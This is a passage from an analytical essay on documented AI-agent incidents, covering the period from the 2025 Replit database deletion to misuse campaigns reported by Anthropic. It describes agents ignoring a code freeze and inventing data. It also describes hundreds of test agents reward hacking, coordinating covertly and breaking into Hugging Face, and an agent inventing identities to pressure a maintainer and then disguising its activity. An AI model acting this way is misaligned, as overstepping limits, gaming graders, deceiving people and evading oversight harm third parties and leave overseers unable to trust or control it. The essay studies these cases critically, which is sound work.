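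Any motive Anthropic had to exaggerate casts more doubt on the adjectives and the percentage in its account than on the basic events. The company was admitting that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks, and Graham repeated the account under oath. Klein was more restrained than the headlines, telling CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator and that "we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic" for that reason.

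### What happened in the following year

Anthropic predicted in its November report that these techniques would spread. In September 2026, it reported that GTG-1002's way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The new report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind five of these operations differed widely.

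| Operation | Who ran it | What the agents did with little supervision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A Russian espionage group | Rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Over 20 organisations targeted, more than 300,000 national identity records taken from one authority |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Searched for unknown flaws and collected documents on a schedule | About 50 organisations targeted, student and citizen records taken |
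| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Did nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among other thefts |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Looked for flaws in websites and exploited them in the same run | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, some 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
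| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets and reviewed code | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

These cases weaken the claim that no one could get a model to do such things, although they involve newer models than GTG-1002 used. Several of the operators also used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build. In the invented example above, a group that downloads the framework saves most of the 480 hours, and Claude's share approaches 91% within the first few dozen targets. These frameworks probably did more than any change in the model to let a lone activist work in a way that had recently required a state-sponsored team.

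The activist gained access to a third of their targets, compared with about 13% for GTG-1002. The comparison is unfair to the Chinese group because the websites of political parties and think tanks are usually easier to break into than the networks of large technology companies. But it suggests that GTG-1002's low rate had as much to do with its choice of targets as with any limit of the method.

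GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, but GTG-50020 later let its agents find and exploit flaws on live systems without asking for approval. Either GTG-1002's operators were being cautious, or models had become reliable enough by 2026 to work without that approval. In the operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money.

Anthropic also now concedes that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", which weakens its earlier emphasis on the percentage. It reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy lets attackers attack more victims, faster and for less money, but the damage to any one victim depends on what the attacker reaches, such as customer records.

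Anthropic says none of the 2026 operations relied on an entirely new technique. But the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and GTG-10007's agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month. The general types of attack are old, but defenders can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Mitchell's remark that there was nothing new to defend against was fair for GTG-1002 but is less fair for these later operations.

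Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own prediction. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common the method is. This time it published indicators of compromise for several of them. It also notes that in July 2026 Microsoft described one of GTG-20006's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Microsoft's description supports part of Anthropic's account, but not the part about Claude's role.

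Google provides the best evidence from outside Anthropic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's assessment of late 2025 was mild, reporting productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware. In February 2026 the group's chief analyst, Hultquist, said in *New report on AI threats* that APT31, a hacking group linked to China, was experimenting with agents to automate reconnaissance. By May, Google was describing attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

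On September 8, Google described an intrusion that its Mandiant division had investigated. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, probably a criminal after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The attacker used this framework to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. It fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet addresses without an operator. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) covers the same findings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

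Mandiant's case is valuable because its investigators traced a real intrusion instead of reading a model's logs. But Google, which owns Mandiant, has a financial interest, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells security services. The intrusion closely resembles Anthropic's description of GTG-1002, with people preparing the instructions and agents carrying them out, but it happened later, when models were more capable. In 2025 itself, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, which makes Anthropic's account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

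No victim of GTG-1002 is known to have come forward, and the public evidence for the campaign still comes from Anthropic. The later cases make it very likely that a group could have worked this way in September 2025, and quite likely that this one did, but they don't show whether Claude did 90% of the work or 60%. Anthropic could answer much of that question, without identifying any victims, by publishing how many messages the operators sent for each target and how often they overruled Claude.

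## What the cases show about the agents and their developers

Almost every case so far became public because someone chose to report it. Lemkin and Gupta posted about their own losses, security companies published their demonstrations, and Anthropic disclosed the extortion and the espionage campaign. People post about losses that make a good story, but an accountant whose agent deleted a client's files will probably keep quiet. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, and labs can disclose only the misuse they notice.

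METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from this search, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for most of these cases because it documented more of its incidents, not because its models behaved worse.

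### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, TIME, 2026), and human editors check each submission. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Voice&Data gives 346 for 2025, probably because editors keep adding cases to past years. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages, and counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

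Neither total measures agent failures. Deepfakes were the most common factor in the 2025 entries, according to Voice&Data. The three examples Stanford HAI describes are hate speech from the chatbot Grok, videos impersonating a Chinese actor, and fake shopping sites. None involves the kind of agent the labs sold in 2025.

The entries also vary in size and accuracy. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 cases in one entry, while OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* covers only the Replit deletion. The Replit entry's AI-written summary mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had his records back by the next day. It also describes the agent as inventing data to cover up the deletion, although the agent had invented the data before the deletion.

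A newer project, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), requires each entry to describe how the agent failed and to mark a detail as missing if the evidence doesn't support it. This should make the records more useful for finding causes, but they still can't show how common the failures are. The registry's paper cites NASA's warning that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

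A failure rate is failures divided by runs, and outsiders know neither number. As an invented example, suppose the public record contains 50 serious deletions by coding agents in one year.

| Share of deletions that become public | Actual deletions | Agent runs in the year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
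| 1 in 2 | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The same 50 reports are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 5,000. Trends are ambiguous too. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, the number of reports per use fell by about 22%.

In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organisations surveyed by Stanford HAI and McKinsey reported an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers all kinds of AI and counts organisations rather than agent runs, so it can't give an incident rate per agent run.

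Regulators may get better records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Under a draft code of practice, these reports would also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Even complete reports would give only the number of failures, so calculating a failure rate would still require the labs to disclose how many runs their agents complete. Until then, arguments from the 2025 cases have to rest on what individual cases establish.

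### Whether agents deserved broad permissions

Lemkin drew a practical lesson from his experience. The Register reports that, after the agent broke his second freeze, he found that Replit couldn't guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. He concluded that the service wasn't ready for its intended customers, people without technical training who wanted to build commercial software. His reasoning extends to other agents:

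1. An agent can do anything that its account is allowed to do, whether or not the task requires it.
2. In 2025, models sometimes requested destructive actions that the user hadn't asked for or had forbidden.
3. Neither written instructions nor permission prompts reliably stopped these actions.
4. Some of the resulting losses were permanent, or would have been without a backup.
5. Users therefore shouldn't have given agents broad permissions over anything they couldn't afford to lose.

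The 2025 cases can't establish that agents were less trustworthy than the people they worked for, because they don't compare the two. Experienced programmers also delete live databases, and the tasks that agents complete correctly rarely get reported. A fair test would give agents and junior programmers the same tasks and access, then compare the damage.

The argument for limiting what agents can change doesn't depend on agents being worse than people, because companies also limit what their own staff can change. Even if the reported cases are unrepresentative, they support the argument's premises, since one well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can ignore a code freeze.

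The missing failure rate matters more for deciding how far to restrict an agent. Suppose a project would take 100 hours to rebuild and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping it on any working day. Over 200 working days the expected loss is 20 hours, so it is worth spending three hours to set up a separate test database. If the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 12 minutes, and the three hours are not worth spending for this one project. Replit could set up separate databases once for all its customers, so the restriction was worthwhile at almost any failure rate. When a task requires access to a live system, such as fixing a fault in it, the right choice depends on the failure rate, which nobody outside the companies knows.

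### Whether disobedient agents had goals of their own

Some people drew the more alarming conclusion that an agent in these cases had acted for a purpose of its own. Replit's agent had the freeze in its instructions and could restate it afterwards, so ignorance doesn't explain the deletion. It also gave Lemkin false information. They argued that an agent that knowingly acts against its user's wishes and then misleads him must be serving either someone else's purpose or its own, and no attacker was involved.

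In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Because tests for scheming may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use, they searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that they class as scheming-related. These included agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deleting emails or files without permission.

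That is 0.38% of the transcripts, but people are more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens in it, so the figure isn't a failure rate. The category is also wide. It may include an agent that deletes a file against instructions, whether the agent had a hidden aim or had lost track of a long conversation.

A badly executed attempt at the assigned task would explain most of the 2025 cases as well as a hidden purpose would. Replit's agent ran a command that programmers use to repair a database, after output suggested that the database was empty. Gupta's agent was moving files, as he had asked. Buying the eggs was a natural next step after finding them. Even the fake data made Lemkin's app look as if it worked, and he had asked for a working app. Models are known to make mistakes, so none of this requires assuming a hidden purpose.

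However, error is a poor explanation if an agent recognises a limit, considers whether to respect it and then crosses it anyway. The 2025 records rarely include what the model wrote before it acted, but much fuller records exist for a set of tests that went wrong in July 2026.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's creators suspected that many of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found one another through a shared service for installing software, left messages there and got access to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face,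 a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The researchers checked 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood what they were doing. Agents often wrote that the behaviour was unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. In a search of all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

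The agents' reasoning also indicates what they wanted. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

- 97 wanted information about the program that scored the test, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared computers or login details.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

Most of this behaviour comes from agents trying to pass the test. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that it had sometimes rewarded such behaviour by accident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it couldn't see. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result.

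(The agents' efforts were also unnecessary. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up that check.)

The agents that helped others are the hardest to explain by their assigned task. To get findings that would be useful to the group, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results. Giving up a task for other agents is different from doing it badly. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to cooperate through an official channel. Some of the agents that volunteered also believed they could no longer pass. Still, no person had asked the agents to form a group and make sacrifices for it, so in a weak sense this was a goal of their own. They seem to have adopted it when they came across the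 group's messages, rather than starting with a plan.

People who studied the incident disagree about how to describe it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself, called it "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicated and concealed things because doing so was useful. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Part of the disagreement is over whether the task was to exploit a particular flaw, which the agents stopped trying to do, or to get a passing score, which they pursued relentlessly.

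OpenAI and METR differ even on the agents' immediate motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If motives remain uncertain with that much evidence, a few screenshots can't establish why Replit's agent acted as it did.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which Fortune (2026) gives as July 7 to 13. METR dates the official start to June 26 but saw almost nothing from before July 7. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to go through the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which is the question that matters most here,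 so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour.

#### A second test, and the differences from 2025

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its own cyber tests, where it recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. According to Scientific American, when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm.

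This agent was deceiving a person, whereas the agents in OpenAI's tests mostly tried to fool automated graders and security checks. That makes its behaviour more worrying, but doesn't show its motive. It could just as easily have been deceiving the maintainer to complete a hacking exercise as to pursue a goal of its own.

The conditions in OpenAI's tests were very different from those in which people used the products of 2025.

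| | Mishaps of 2025 | OpenAI's tests of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models on general sale | About 95% of the agents used an internal research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Ordinary work, such as building an app or moving files | Hacking, often by a route that didn't exist |
| Safeguards | The product's own, though some users had turned off prompts | No production instructions, cyber safeguards or automatic review |
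| Number of agents | Usually one, working for one user | Tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 made contact |
| Effort allowed | Whatever the product permitted | Sometimes far more than OpenAI's products permit |

OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident suggest that these differences matter a great deal. When it gave the agents the harness and standing instructions of its Codex product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, and nobody has reported replicating it independently. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a shopping assistant from the year before would behave like an unreleased hacking model.

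The 2026 tests show that a model trying to produce a passing result can recognise a limit and cross it anyway. This makes it more plausible that Replit's agent knowingly overrode the freeze rather than losing track of it. Even then, it would have been misbehaving to complete its task. An agent that pursued the same unrequested outcome across unrelated tasks, and did worse at each of them as a result, would be better evidence of independent goals. None of the 2025 cases seems to fit that description.

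### Whether serious harm requires an agent with its own goals

An agent without goals of its own can still be dangerous. In the extortion and espionage campaigns, people chose the victims and the purpose, and Claude Code carried out steps towards it. The extortionist obtained patient records and social security numbers, which is serious harm to the people concerned. If this account is right, a person with bad intentions and a competent agent can cause serious harm even when the agent isn't strongly goal-directed, where "strongly goal-directed" means holding an aim across different tasks and resisting attempts to change it.

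Anthropic came close to this position in September 2026, when it described autonomy and harm as separate axes. OpenAI's technical report makes a related prediction that criminals will develop groups of agents like those in its tests and use them "to deliberately attack organizational targets". The criminals would then give the agents a hostile aim from the start, so the agents wouldn't need to arrive at one by accident.

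A sceptic can dispute both halves of the argument. The harm that agents demonstrably added in 2025 was limited, since GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its targets and the Nx malware would have stolen most of its secrets without any agents. People were also indispensable, because they built the framework, approved the break-ins and caught the model's false claims. On this view, the cases are about criminals using a new tool, and the agents deserve little of the attention.

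The argument already assumes that a person supplied the aim, so a person's involvement hardly counts against it. The need for a person does suggest a limit on the danger, because the number of such campaigns depends on how many people want to run them, and police can arrest people. But this limit is weaker if each person can attack many more victims.

The point about limited harm is stronger. Human hackers have stolen patient records for years, so the extortion case supports the argument only if the agent enabled more theft than would otherwise have happened. That seems likely, given the pace of the operation, but nobody knows how much the same person would have stolen without the agent. The argument is easier to defend for 2026, when Anthropic reported larger thefts, than for 2025.

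The argument can also be taken too far, because a system may need no goals of its own but still need some determination to pursue the goals it is given. An agent that gave up at the first error message would have been little use to an extortionist. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did. The persistence that customers pay for therefore seems useful to criminals too, and under pressure it can lead an agent to exceed its limits.

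The division between people's aims and agents' actions was also clearer in 2025 than later. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions in the 2026 test incidents. People gave the agents the aim of passing a hacking test, and the agents themselves came up with the idea of attacking Hugging Face.

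### What the labs knew when they released the agents

The case against the labs begins with their own documents, which show that OpenAI knew Operator made mistakes and Anthropic knew some attacks still worked on its browser agent. Both companies released the products anyway, and some of the people at risk had no say in the decision. If the labs could have given the agents less access or waited longer to release them, they share responsibility for the foreseeable harm.

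In 2025, Willison made many of the same points about Claude for Chrome. An expert quoted by Common Dreams in 2026 also complained that "hyperbolic marketing" encourages people to use AI for riskier tasks. Such advertisements compete with the warnings in safety documents, and many more people see the advertisements.

The labs published the evidence themselves, so they can hardly deny that they knew. Their defence is that they warned users, released the products in stages and learned from use. They also improved their products. For example, OpenAI's Codex now has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face transcripts it examined. Such a reviewer might well have stopped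 a clean-up command that ended in the user's home directory.

Learning from use depends on someone acting on the warning signs, and OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some reason for doubt:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
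- On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the tests two days later.
- On July 11, the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. They arose in an internal test of an unreleased model, so they don't establish that OpenAI neglected warnings about its 2025 products. But warnings about a released product should be harder to notice, because they are scattered among a great many customers, most of whom never report anything, whereas OpenAI controlled every machine in the test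 environment.

A staged release benefits the public only if the public also learns from it. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. The effects of models after release were among the things companies disclosed least about. Users deciding how much access to give an agent therefore had less information than the company selling it.

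How much blame the labs deserve depends mainly on whether they had a reasonable alternative. Withholding agents until they were completely safe would have meant giving up a lot. Limiting the agents' access was more realistic. OpenAI did this with the first cloud version of Codex, then relaxed the limits within weeks.
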